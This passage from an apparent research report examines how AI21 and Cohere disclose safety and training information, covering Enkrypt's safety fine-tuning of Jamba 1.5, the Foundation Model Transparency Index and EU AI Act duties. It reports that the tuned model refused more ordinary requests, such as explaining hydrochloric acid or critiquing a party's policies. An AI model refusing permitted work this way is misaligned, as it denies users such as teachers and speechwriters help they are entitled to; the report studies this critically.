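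AI21 (2025) also answered a questionnaire from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which published the answers on 22 April. AI21 reported that it hires outside firms, which it didn't name, to test its models, and that it often repeats their tests internally and compares the results. It named three public benchmarks it uses for toxic language and truthfulness, but gave no scores. It had no programme to reward people who report problems.

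Some of AI21's answers to the OECD barely address the questions. When asked how it shares information about incidents, the company replied with a paragraph about its academic roots, a new model design and its high score in a Stanford transparency index. It gave nearly the same paragraph in answer to several other questions. AI21 answered yes when asked whether it communicates its risk management policies to the public, and gave the address of its trust portal.

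### Jamba 1.5a

AI21 published its clearest before-and-after safety results in April 2025. *Jamba 1.5a* (Boettcher, 2025) describes a project with Enkrypt AI, which sells AI safety services, to make Jamba 1.5 Mini safer. Shanen Boettcher was AI21's chief AI policy officer.

Enkrypt attacked the model to find its weaknesses, then wrote 690 training prompts aimed at them and added more than 50,000 from its general collection. Each training example paired an acceptable answer with an unacceptable one, and training made the model more likely to give acceptable answers. Enkrypt then tested the new version, Jamba 1.5a, in five areas. Lower scores in this table are better.

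| Test | Jamba 1.5 Mini | Jamba 1.5a | Claude 3 Haiku | Cohere's Aya 23 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 61.67 | 14.44 | 12.78 | 58.89 |
| Bias | 87.86 | 81.65 | 87.08 | 90.44 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 14.00 | 10.33 | 7.33 | 9.17 |
| Toxic language | 13.64 | 2.73 | 0.55 | 13.36 |
| Insecure code | 78.67 | 49.78 | 46.67 | 80.44 |

Harmful content dropped by more than three-quarters. Bias hardly changed, although AI21 described the model as more balanced. Boettcher also wrote that Jamba 1.5a "bests" Claude 3 Haiku for safe business use, based on its higher place in Enkrypt's ranking, but Haiku did better on four of the five tests above, all except bias.

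The training also made the model refuse more. On Arena Hard, a general test of difficult requests, it fully or partly refused 10.2% of prompts, up from 3%. It refused to explain how to make hydrochloric acid, a common laboratory chemical, and to write a critique of the US Republican Party's positions on abortion and welfare. Its overall score fell only slightly, from 43.4 to 42.9, but that average may understate the effect on users such as chemistry teachers and speechwriters.

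Enkrypt had a commercial interest in the result. It supplied the training data, carried out the training and ran all the safety tests, and the paper advertises its methods as industry-leading. Enkrypt also built part of the training data from weaknesses it had found with its own attacks, and the paper doesn't explain how it kept the test prompts separate from the training prompts. If the two were similar, the model may have learned to handle Enkrypt's prompts better than other testers' prompts. AI21 and Enkrypt published the 690 prompts, so another tester could write new ones and check for this.

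The results went out of date quickly. AI21 Labs says it deprecated Jamba 1.5 Mini on 6 May 2025, meaning it stopped recommending the model and prepared to withdraw it. A customer using a Jamba2 model from January 2026 can't assume that it behaves like either version in the table.

### What outside tests add

Enkrypt tested Aya 23 8B, a small multilingual model from Cohere, on insecure code and weapons, two subjects missing from Cohere's safety results for Command A. Aya's score of 80.44 on insecure code was the worst of the six models in the paper. Cohere's own framework rates insecure code as one of the likelier harms, so it would be natural for Cohere to publish a result on it. Aya is too small and too old to show how Command A+ would do, and Enkrypt sells a remedy for the problems it measures, but buyers can still ask Cohere about the score.

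Researchers can run such tests on Command A+ without asking Cohere. In its documentation, Cohere applies its Usage Policy to the versions it supplies to customers and lists the open version separately, under the Apache licence. That licence doesn't restrict benchmarking or publication, unlike the contracts for Cohere's hosted service. The most compressed version runs on two Nvidia H100 chips, which a university or a bank can rent.

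*How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts* shows that this kind of work is practical. The paper tests whether parts of Command A+ specialise in particular tasks by switching them off, and finds that most of the apparent specialisation disappears. It records the exact version of the model, and its results are public so that others can check them. A safety researcher could work the same way with a few hundred questions about avoiding money-laundering checks, and publish how often the model helps.

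## Are business-focused vendors less open than other AI companies?

The three highest scorers in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, including AI21, all sold mainly to businesses. Academic researchers compile the index by scoring AI developers on what they make public. One might expect business-focused vendors to be more secretive than the makers of consumer chatbots, because they can answer customers in private and so have less need to publish. The top three companies' lead is widest on how they build their models and nearly disappears on safety testing. Cohere declined to take part in the index.

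### How the researchers score a company

Researchers at Stanford and other American universities published editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. Each edition has 100 indicators, which are yes-or-no questions about whether a company discloses a particular fact about its most important model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) divides the current indicators into three groups. The 34 "upstream" indicators cover what goes into a model, such as training data, the people who label it, computing power and energy. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks and release. The 36 "downstream" indicators cover what happens once people use it.

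A company earns a point for giving a clear enough answer, even an unflattering one. Stanford CRFM gave AI21 a point for disclosing that its data annotators in Israel earn between $60,000 and $150,000, and another for stating that its Jamba model did not support two common protocols for AI agents. AI21 also got the point for explaining how it protects the model's parameters from theft, because anyone can download them and they need no such protection.

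In April 2025 the researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to write their own reports. The researchers wrote reports on six others that they considered too important to leave out, using public documents that an AI agent helped them find. Two people then scored every indicator separately. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion.

Each company had a week to respond to its draft scores, and many continued to contest them in emails and meetings. Scores rose by 9.7 points on average during this stage. AI21 gained 19 points, the most of any company, so its draft score was 47.

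### The 2025 scores

| Company | Score out of 100 | Main customers | Who wrote the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Businesses | IBM |
| Writer | 72 | Businesses | Writer |
| AI21 | 66 | Businesses | AI21 |
| Anthropic | 46 | Both | The researchers |
| Google | 41 | Both | Google |
| Amazon | 39 | Businesses | Amazon |
| OpenAI | 35 | Both | OpenAI |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Both | The researchers |
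| Meta | 31 | Consumers | Meta |
| Alibaba | 26 | Both | The researchers |
| Mistral | 18 | Both | The researchers |
| Midjourney | 14 | Consumers | The researchers |
| xAI | 14 | Both | The researchers |

The paper gives two different scores for Anthropic (43 and 46) and for Meta (28 and 31). Only the higher scores fit the published average of 40.69.

That average was 58 in 2024, but companies changed less than the drop suggests. Only nine indicators stayed the same, many became stricter, and the researchers added four companies that all scored below average. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell from about 55 to 49.

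Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave the four business-focused companies an average score of 68, against 29 for the other nine. The gap was especially large upstream, where the business-focused companies earned about five times as many points. The overall upstream average was 9.2 out of 34, which implies roughly 21 points for the business-focused companies and 4 for the rest. IBM earned all 34. It disclosed that its Granite model cost about $10 million to build, and Writer, which sells AI to large companies, reported a cost of $7 million to $8 million for its own model. No other company gave a figure.

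The researchers classed a company as business-focused if it offered its main model through its own programming interface but had no consumer app on the Google Play Store. They classed companies with both as hybrids. That group includes Anthropic and Mistral, although both sell heavily to businesses. Moving these two into the business group would lower its average to 56, still twice the average of the remaining seven companies.

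A more serious problem is that all four business-focused companies wrote their own reports, while only three of the other nine did. Companies that wrote their own averaged 54, and the rest averaged 25. Some of that difference arises because a company can reveal facts that no outsider could find, such as how it organises its staff. On 59% of the upstream indicators, only companies that wrote their own reports scored.

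Leaving out the six reports the researchers wrote makes the comparison fairer. The business-focused companies still average 68, and Google, OpenAI and Meta average 36. The lead shrinks from 39 points to 32, so the reporting method explains only a small part of it.

Companies that volunteer to write their own reports may also be more open to begin with. Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that a company can meet only with something already public, such as its terms of use or a downloadable model. Companies that wrote their own reports met 4.6 of the six on average, and the others met 3.5.

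Four companies are also too few to support a general rule. Amazon scored slightly below the average for all 13, and without IBM the business group's average would be 59. Wan and colleagues disclose that Stanford's research centre has partnerships with IBM and Google, and say these did not affect the scores.

### How AI21 moved up, and how recent the pattern is

AI21 scored 25 in 2023, when the researchers used only what companies had already published. That score put it second-to-last among the six companies in every edition. By 2025 it ranked first of the six (Stanford University, 2025).

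The whole rise in AI21's score came in 2024, when it jumped to 75. That was the first year in which companies submitted reports, and roughly half of AI21's points came from information it had never published before. The same was true of Writer and of Aleph Alpha, the German company that now appears to be part of Cohere. On average, companies in the 2024 edition disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators.

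Companies compiled these reports within months, so they must have had much of the information already. They had probably chosen to withhold some of it, such as the amount of computing power they used for training. They may not have thought to write down other details. Several companies, for example, confirmed that they had not used human labour to create training data.

Some of AI21's new openness did not last. In Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Labs* (2024), the company disclosed that it had trained its Jurassic-2 model on 1.2 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, and gave figures for computing power, electricity and carbon emissions. It disclosed none of these for Jamba 1.6 in 2025. When the researchers asked for the size of the training data, AI21 gave them the size of the model. Its total score fell by nine points, although the stricter indicators may account for part of that.

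Business-focused companies also took the lead only recently. The next table follows the companies in the 2025 edition back through earlier editions, using the 2025 categories throughout.

| Edition | Business-focused, average | Others, average | Companies included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18.5 | 44.5 | AI21 and Amazon; Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI |
| 2024 | 59.0 | 52.4 | The same, with IBM and Writer; Mistral |
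| 2025 | 68.0 | 34.2 | The same as in 2024 |

The common assumption that business-focused vendors are less open would have looked correct in 2023, when AI21 scored 25 and Amazon scored 12, far below the better-known developers. Including Cohere, which scored close to that year's overall average of 37, would not have changed the comparison much. About two-thirds of the business-focused vendors' relative gain between 2024 and 2025 came from lower scores at other companies, mainly Mistral, Meta and OpenAI, and the rest came from higher scores at IBM and Writer. Selling to businesses can't be enough to make a company open, because AI21 and Amazon were already doing so when they received their low 2023 scores.

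### Why Cohere is missing

Cohere dropped out of the index after the first edition. The researchers contacted it again for 2025, and it declined, as did 01.AI, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Microsoft and Nvidia. Wan and colleagues report some of the reasons without naming the companies. One said its staff were too busy to prepare a report, and another did not consider itself an AI developer. A third replied that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that focus on enterprise customers.

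That last answer could have come from Cohere, Adobe, Microsoft or Nvidia, which all sell to businesses. The argument is somewhat persuasive for a few indicators. One covers the five largest enterprises that use the model, and another covers the five largest government contracts, which a vendor may have promised to keep secret. However, the researchers generally give the point to a company that explains that a contract forbids it to answer. The argument is a much weaker reason to refuse altogether, since IBM, Writer and AI21 sell to the same kind of customer and scored highest.

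Cohere's absence also reflects the researchers' choice, since they could have written a report on it themselves, as they did for Anthropic and Mistral. Even if Cohere had scored 14, the same as xAI and Midjourney, the business group's average would have fallen from 68 to 57, which is not enough to reverse the result.

Some business-focused vendors might be less open than other AI companies. None of the six companies that the researchers scored without a company report was business-focused, so the business group consists entirely of volunteers. If the vendors that decline have the least to disclose, the group's published average is too high by an unknown amount. This problem is growing, as the share of contacted companies that agreed to write reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

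A web search on 6 December 2026 found no 2026 edition. If the researchers choose Command A+ next time and score Cohere from its public documents, Cohere will probably not earn the point for publishing risk test results, because the model's launch documents contain none.

### The scores on safety alone

Ten of the 100 indicators are directly about a model's risks and what the developer does to reduce them. Five cover which risks the company considered, what its tests found before release, whether outsiders can repeat those tests, who tested the model before launch and on what terms, and which outside testers it hired. The other five cover measures to make the model safer or protect it (mitigations), including whether the company shows that these measures work.

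Another seven indicators cover monitoring after release, such as rewards for reporting problems, legal protection for well-meaning researchers and disclosure of misuse. The table shows how many points three business-focused companies and three better-known developers earned in each group of indicators.

| Company | Risks (5) | Mitigations (5) | Both (10) | Monitoring after release (7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
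| IBM | 5 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| AI21 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Writer | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Google | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

IBM, AI21 and Writer average 78 on the whole index, while the other three average 41. On the ten indicators for risks and mitigations, the averages are nearly equal, at 6.3 and 5.7. IBM accounts for the small lead, since AI21 and Writer average 5, below both Anthropic and OpenAI. The business-focused companies do better on monitoring after release, averaging 6 of 7 points against 4 for the others.

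A buyer who chose a vendor by its total score could therefore be disappointed. Writer's total score was more than twice OpenAI's, but Writer did not publish the results of risk tests when it released its models. Only AI21, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI did, and only the last three published evidence of how well their safeguards worked.

AI21 earned its point for test results by linking to a leaderboard run by Enkrypt, the firm that had also helped make its earlier model safer. It did not earn the point for showing that its safeguards worked, because its before-and-after figures were for Jamba 1.5 and the researchers were scoring Jamba 1.6. It lost another point because it named Enkrypt and Haize Labs as paid testers but did not disclose how much control AI21 had over their analysis or its publication.

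Companies can also earn the same point for disclosing very different amounts of information. IBM earned one for its answer on risk tests, which gave seven scores between 0.81 and 0.87, where higher is better, for harms such as deception, violence and leaks of personal information. The scores that Wan and colleagues quote are for a Granite 3.0 model, although the index covers Granite 3.3. OpenAI and Anthropic, which publish long system cards, got the same point. To find out whether a model will explain how to avoid money-laundering checks, the bank would have to read the documents themselves, and might still not find an answer.

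### Why the business-focused companies scored higher

Wan and colleagues suggest that customers are part of the reason. A business that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks, so it wants to know what data the developer used and how it tested the result. A consumer choosing a chatbot can do less with that information. AI21 Labs gave a similar explanation in 2024, writing that companies had been asking all language model providers for more transparency.

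Customers' demands probably affect what vendors disclose about training data, which also concerned the public agencies that Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed. But a vendor can answer its customers under an NDA, so their demands don't explain why it would make the information public. Buyers also seem unlikely to have asked for everything IBM disclosed, such as how much water it used in training.

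Another possibility is that these companies risk less by publishing. Copyright holders have sued several developers over their training data, and Anthropic settled one case for $1.5 billion. A list of sources could help future plaintiffs. AI21 is a smaller target, and it named BookCorpus, a collection of books, among its sources. But lower legal risk doesn't explain IBM's score, since IBM has plenty of money to pay damages and still answered every upstream question.

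IBM may have had fewer technical secrets to protect. The developers whose models probably took the most computing power to train disclose the least about how much they used. Google declined to give its figures partly because they could help competitors work out its methods, and Anthropic described the information as proprietary on 27 of the 100 indicators. A company with a $10 million model has less reason to worry about rivals copying it. The need to protect technical secrets fits the upstream scores better than the fear of lawsuits does, although secretive companies such as Midjourney show that it can't be the whole explanation.

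The wish for attention best explains the timing. AI21 Labs cited its new score in *AI21 receives a top score on Stanford University transparency index* (2024) to call itself "the vendor of choice for enterprises". IBM advertises its first place to buyers on its *Granite trust, safety and security* page, and it wrote almost all its answers in the format of the researchers' examples. A good ranking brings publicity to a company that few people have heard of, while OpenAI has much less to gain from one. AI21 could not have pursued a ranking before the index existed. This account is consistent with *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, in which Stanford HAI concludes that scores depend mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency.

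Information is no less useful when a company publishes it for publicity, but that motive gives the company a reason to concentrate on whatever earns points. More than three times as many indicators cover upstream matters as cover risks and mitigations, so a company can rank highly while publishing little about safety.

The scoring rules may also favour vendors that can't see how customers use their models. Under the 2025 rules, a company can earn a point by saying that it doesn't have the information and naming who does. Writer and IBM both told the researchers that they lacked important information from the businesses that run their models. Writer earned all five points for usage data, probably some of them this way, even though no company published detailed figures on how much people used its main model. Anthropic, which had published an analysis of a million conversations with its chatbot,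 earned three.

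## What does EU law make these vendors disclose, and to whom?

The EU's AI Act requires Cohere to publish a summary of the data it used to train Command A+. The Act probably does not require Cohere to show anyone, even a regulator, how often the model gives harmful answers.

The EU AI Act has applied to new general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025. These models can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build them into their products. Guidelines from the European Commission, the EU's executive, add a rough test of more than 10^23 computing operations during training, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025). Article 53 gives the models' developers four duties, each meant for a different reader.

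| What the developer must prepare | Who can read it |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation on the model and its training | The AI Office, on request, and national authorities through the AI Office |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Downstream providers |
| A policy for complying with EU copyright law | Nobody outside the company, unless the developer publishes it or a regulator asks |
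| A summary of the training content | Everyone |

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. A downstream provider is a company that builds a product on another company's model. A bank in Frankfurt that built its own assistant on Command A+ would probably count as one, even if only its employees used the assistant. A bank that bought a finished assistant probably would not.

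### Which details go to which reader

Developers can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code drafted by independent experts. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The transparency chapter includes the *Model Documentation Form*, where crosses beside each field show who may receive the answer. The table lists some of the fields.

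| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intended or prohibited uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the developer cleaned the data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | No |
| Computing used in training | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
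| Energy used in training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Measures against bias in the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hardware and software needed | No | No | Yes |

The form has no field for safety test results. A developer has to state how much test data it used, but not how the model scored.

Regulators also get some information that a customer might need more. A bank that plans to summarise loan files would want to know what Cohere did about bias in the training data, but only regulators get that information. The appliedAI Institute's *Code of Practice Position Paper* criticised a draft of the form for withholding the model's architecture, data management and energy use from downstream providers. Under the final version, downstream providers get the architecture and a description of how the developer cleaned the data, but not the energy figures.

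The code also gives downstream providers a more promising right, outside the form, to request further information they need for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model in their own product. A developer that has signed the code must normally answer within 14 days, although it may protect its trade secrets. The Frankfurt bank could use this right to ask how often Command A+ helps with money laundering. Cohere might reply that the bank can test that itself, or that the details of its tests are confidential. But an error rate reveals little about how to build a model, so a refusal on grounds of trade secrecy would be hard to justify. Cohere's standard contracts give customers no right to safety evaluation results, so this may be customers' best legal basis for requesting them.

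### Confidentiality

The documentation given to regulators is also private. Article 78 of the Act requires the authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, and to keep the documents secure. The code applies the same safeguards to what downstream providers receive, so the bank could not simply post Cohere's answers online.

The AI Office doesn't automatically receive a completed form for every model. It must request the information, state its legal basis and purpose, and ask only for the items it strictly needs. National authorities must request the information through the AI Office, for example when checking a high-risk product that one company built on another's model. Developers must keep each version of the documentation for ten years after the model's release, but officials may never read it.

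The code encourages developers to consider publishing some of this information, and Cohere seems to have done so. Its documentation page for Command A+ lists the model's provider, release date, dependencies, architecture, inputs, outputs, size, distribution and required hardware, in much the same order as the form. The page gives the exact number of parameters, although downstream providers are entitled only to a range. It omits the computing power, energy and amount of training data, which the form reserves for regulators. EU law may have made Cohere's public documentation somewhat fuller, though not on safety testing.

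### Which chapters Cohere signed

Cohere announced in *Secure and responsible AI for Europe* (2025) that it intended to sign the code. Cohere (2026) later wrote that it had signed the code, in a post about a separate code for labelling AI-generated content. Neither post names any chapters.

The European Commission lists 21 companies as signatories, including Cohere, Aleph Alpha, IBM and Writer. It separately notes that xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Cohere's listing has no such restriction, so the transparency and copyright chapters apply to it.

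Cohere's commitment to the safety chapter is less clear, because that chapter is for developers of models with systemic risk. The European Commission lets other developers sign it voluntarily but expects them to specify which models it will cover. Neither the list nor Cohere's posts name such a model. Cohere's presence on the list is therefore weak evidence that it follows the safety chapter for Command A+.

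AI21 is not on the list of signatories. It can still comply in other ways, but it would have to explain its measures to the AI Office, which warns that non-signatories may get more requests for information.

### Does the open-source exemption cover Command A+?

Cohere may not owe the AI Office or the bank any documentation on Command A+. Article 53 exempts a developer from providing both sets of documentation if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the model's parameters, architecture and information on how to use it. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

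Command A+ appears to qualify. Anyone can download it under the Apache 2.0 licence, and Cohere (2026) called it open-source at launch. But Cohere also sells access to it through its hosted product, Model Vault, and Microsoft offers it to Azure cloud customers (*Cohere-command-a-plus-05-2026*).

The preamble to the Act states that the open-source exceptions do not cover AI components that a company charges for or otherwise earns money from, including through technical support or a software platform. It adds that posting a component in an open repository does not in itself count as earning money from it.

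Cohere could argue that it gives the model away and charges only for running it, since a company with its own chips can use Command A+ for any purpose without paying Cohere. And if selling a hosted version cancelled the exemption, few businesses could afford to release open models.

However, the preamble expressly mentions services and platforms, and a Model Vault customer pays Cohere to use Command A+. That customer also resembles the buyer of any closed model, who would be entitled to the documentation.

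Cohere's case is therefore stronger for the downloaded model than for the hosted one. But the Act exempts models rather than ways of supplying them, and Cohere supplies the same model both ways. Only the AI Office or a court can settle the question.

The bank would lose the most if the exemption applied, because the 14-day commitment would no longer cover the model. The AI Office could still ask Cohere for the information it needs to check whether the model qualifies. Cohere may answer the bank anyway. Its training summary gives an email address for messages with the subject line "AI Act Request", which is how signatories are supposed to receive such questions under the code.

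### Is Command A+ a model with systemic risk?

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Cohere has not published a figure for Command A+, but outsiders can estimate one, because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

The calculation uses only the 25 billion parameters that Command A+ applies to any one token. If Cohere trained it on 10 trillion tokens:

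6 × 25 billion × 10 trillion = 1.5 × 10^24 operations

That is 15% of the threshold. To reach the threshold, Cohere would have needed far more text:

10^25 / (6 × 25 billion) ≈ 67 trillion tokens

Using all 218 billion parameters would give about 1.3 × 10^25 floating-point operations for the same 10 trillion tokens, and would wrongly put the model above the threshold.

The training summary can narrow this down only partly. Developers choose one of three ranges for the size of their text data: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. A single pass over text in the middle range would put Command A+ at 1.5 × 10^24 operations at most. The top range has no upper limit, so it would not settle the question. The ranges also measure only the size of the collection, so a developer that trained on the same text several times would use more computing power than the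 size suggests.

The Act also counts computing used to generate synthetic training data. Cohere says it generated such data with its own models, including Command A, which has 111 billion parameters. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so Cohere would have needed to generate about 38 trillion tokens with Command A to raise the total from 1.5 × 10^24 operations to the threshold of 10^25. Command A+ is therefore very likely below the threshold.

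The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as having systemic risk. In its answers to common questions, it says that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive. Cohere built Command A+ to carry out tasks with software tools, so the Commission could in principle designate it, but Cohere's documentation for the model mentions no designation.

### What Cohere would owe for a riskier model

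If the model did have systemic risk, Article 55 would require Cohere to evaluate the model, reduce the risks found, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The safety chapter of the code would also require Cohere to have a framework for managing severe risks and to notify the AI Office of it. Cohere's present framework would probably need substantial changes, because the code requires developers to define levels of risk in advance and justify which they accept, while Cohere mainly asks whether a new model is noticeably worse than earlier ones.

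Before release, Cohere would send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report. According to Latham & Watkins, this report covers the model's design, the developer's assessment of systemic risks, and any available reports from outside evaluators or security auditors. The report has to be updated if, for example, a serious incident undermines the developer's reasons for considering the risks acceptable.

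The full report isn't public. Developers must publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The public might therefore see only what the developer chooses to publish of a dangerous model's test results, although a regulator would have them.

Even this report might not answer the bank's question, because it covers systemic risks, which are large-scale harms such as serious damage to public health or security. A model that explains to one employee how to split a payment causes a more ordinary harm, which a developer could leave out of the report.

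### What the training summary reveals

Cohere put Command A+ on the EU market on 20 May 2026. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), a developer should publish the summary no later than the day the model goes on the market. Cohere's seven-page summary is version 1 and was last updated on 31 July, two days before the AI Office gained the power to fine companies. A search in December 2026 found no earlier version, so the summary was 72 days late unless Cohere posted one that has since disappeared.

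In the summary, Cohere names one source of training data, Common Crawl, a free archive of text from billions of web pages. It says its other public datasets cover fields such as education, government, science and technology.

That may not be enough for the images. A developer must name every public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data it used for a given type of content. Cohere refers to public datasets with image content but names none. If no single dataset exceeded 3%, Cohere must have used at least 34 of them, since 33 datasets at 3% each add up to only 99%. That is possible, but Cohere may also have left out a dataset it should have named.

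The clearest gap is that Cohere named no website domains. The Commission's template requires developers to list the domain names, such as "example.com", that supplied the most content. A large company must list the top 10%, while a small or medium-sized one can list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer. Until August 2025 the company collected some web data with its own crawler, a program that visits pages and copies their contents. Cohere wrote only that the most relevant domains include "educational, government, science and technology, code, and general-purpose content".

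Cohere could argue that a description of the domains is enough, because the Commission's notice refers to a "summarised narrative form", but the template calls for a list and suggests attaching it as a file. Cohere doesn't have to list sites that it obtained only through Common Crawl, because the template treats that as a public dataset. Data that outside suppliers collected for their own purposes may also fall under a separate heading. Neither exception covers what Cohere's own crawler collected.

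A newspaper publisher in Madrid therefore can't find out from the summary whether Cohere copied its articles. The Commission recommends that developers answer such questions on request, but this is voluntary, so Cohere could decline.

Cohere is also vague about the synthetic data used to train Command A+. It names Command A as a source and adds that it "may use other AI models". A developer should name any model on the market that it used to generate training data. Because Cohere doesn't say which other models it used, if any, readers can't tell whether Command A+ learned partly from a competitor's answers.

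Two details in the summary don't match Cohere's documentation page. The summary names Cohere Germany GmbH as the provider, while the page names Cohere Inc., the Canadian company. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, but Cohere marks the field for a representative as not applicable, which would be correct only if the German company is the provider. The summary also gives April 2026 as the latest date of data collection, while the page gives a knowledge cutoff of 1 April 2025. Both dates could be right if Cohere used the newer data mainly to teach the model skills, but Cohere doesn't explain the difference.

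The summary adds little safety information to Cohere's documentation page, except that the company belongs to the Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet. The template covers only data, so even a complete summary would not describe how the model behaves.

### How other developers' summaries compare

In January 2026, five months after the duty took effect, hardly any developer had published a summary. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found four labelled summaries and a similarly structured Microsoft document on its Phi-4 model. It found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI.

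The researchers scored the five documents with 242 questions, such as whether the developer gives a contact address and whether that address is more specific than a general company one. Each answer earned a full point, half a point or nothing, and important questions counted for more. They then combined the points into a transparency score, for clear, complete, consistent and correct information, and a usefulness score, for information that readers can easily find and understand.

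| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

Bielik lost points for sending readers to outside papers for details of its public data. In the Phi-4 document, Microsoft answered a question about public data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The researchers were unsure whether Microsoft intended the document to be a public summary, so Phi-4's score may be unfair.

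The scores measure how well a developer filled in the template, which isn't quite the same as how much it revealed. Bria AI did well partly because it trained only on licensed data, about which the template requires little detail. The researchers could not check what data the developers had used, and generally accepted their statements unless something in the summary contradicted them. One researcher scored each summary and another checked the result, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two matching independent scores would be.

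Many more developers have published since then. A copy of the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* from 2 December 2026 reports 80 summaries, of which the lab, a Trinity College group, had graded 64. The summary for Command A+ got a C for both transparency and usefulness. The lab's *Methodology* labels a C "Marginal" and requires a score of at least 50% for it. The lab considers a summary with that grade neither transparent nor useful. The grades are the researchers' own and are not findings by the AI Office.

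Cohere's competitors did little better. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 got a C and a D+. But Aleph Alpha's Kolibri-1 got an A+ for transparency and a C+ for usefulness. Aleph Alpha is now apparently part of Cohere, so Cohere may already have people who know how to write a fuller summary.

The group also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but for which it found none. Three are from Cohere: North Mini Code 1.0, Tiny Aya Base and North Micro Vision Instruct. The list is preliminary, and some small models may have been trained with too little computing power to count as general-purpose.

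Four of IBM's Granite models and two of Writer's models are on the same list, although both companies came near the top of the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A company that fully answers researchers' questions about one model may not publish the legal document for the next.

AI21 is not on any of the group's lists. Its two Jamba models from January 2026 would have needed a summary if they count as general-purpose models and AI21 offered them in the EU. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025, such as Command A and Jamba 1.5.

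### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, until 2 August 2026, the AI Office could not punish a developer that ignored these duties. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine is therefore €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million.

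The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, so outsiders can't tell whether Cohere was among them.

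These requests show that the EU's approach depends on a model's category. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Cohere would probably not have had to answer the additional questions for Command A+. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then fine the company for not replying.

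The AI Office can check whether Cohere filled in its training summary correctly and require changes, such as adding a list of domains. It won't investigate whether Cohere used a particular newspaper's articles; the publisher would have to pursue that under copyright law. In mid-October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described incidents at AI labs as the first test of the new powers, so incomplete summaries may not be the regulator's most urgent concern.

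Customers can now bring problems to the regulator. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers under the Act, writes that the AI Office has opened a reporting channel for downstream providers, a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool. If Cohere refused to explain the limitations of Command A+ and the open-source exemption did not apply, the Frankfurt bank could report the refusal without suing Cohere.

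The Commission has also proposed amending the Act to delay the rules for high-risk AI systems in areas such as employment and law enforcement by up to 16 months, and to give the AI Office more responsibility for products built on general-purpose models. None of the changes the Commission describes would remove a duty under Article 53. The delay could still affect the bank, because the Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. If the bank's loan-file assistant is one of these systems, the bank will have to document and manage the assistant's risks itself, and a national authority could then ask the AI Office to obtain Cohere's technical documentation.

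## What do governments outside the EU learn, and how?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of the most powerful AI models to report on safety, but Cohere's models are probably too small to be covered. AI21 is even less likely to come under these laws because it is halting development of its language models. Governments outside the EU therefore depend on what Cohere discloses voluntarily, what they ask for as buyers, and what bank supervisors can get through Cohere's customers.

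### State laws on frontier models

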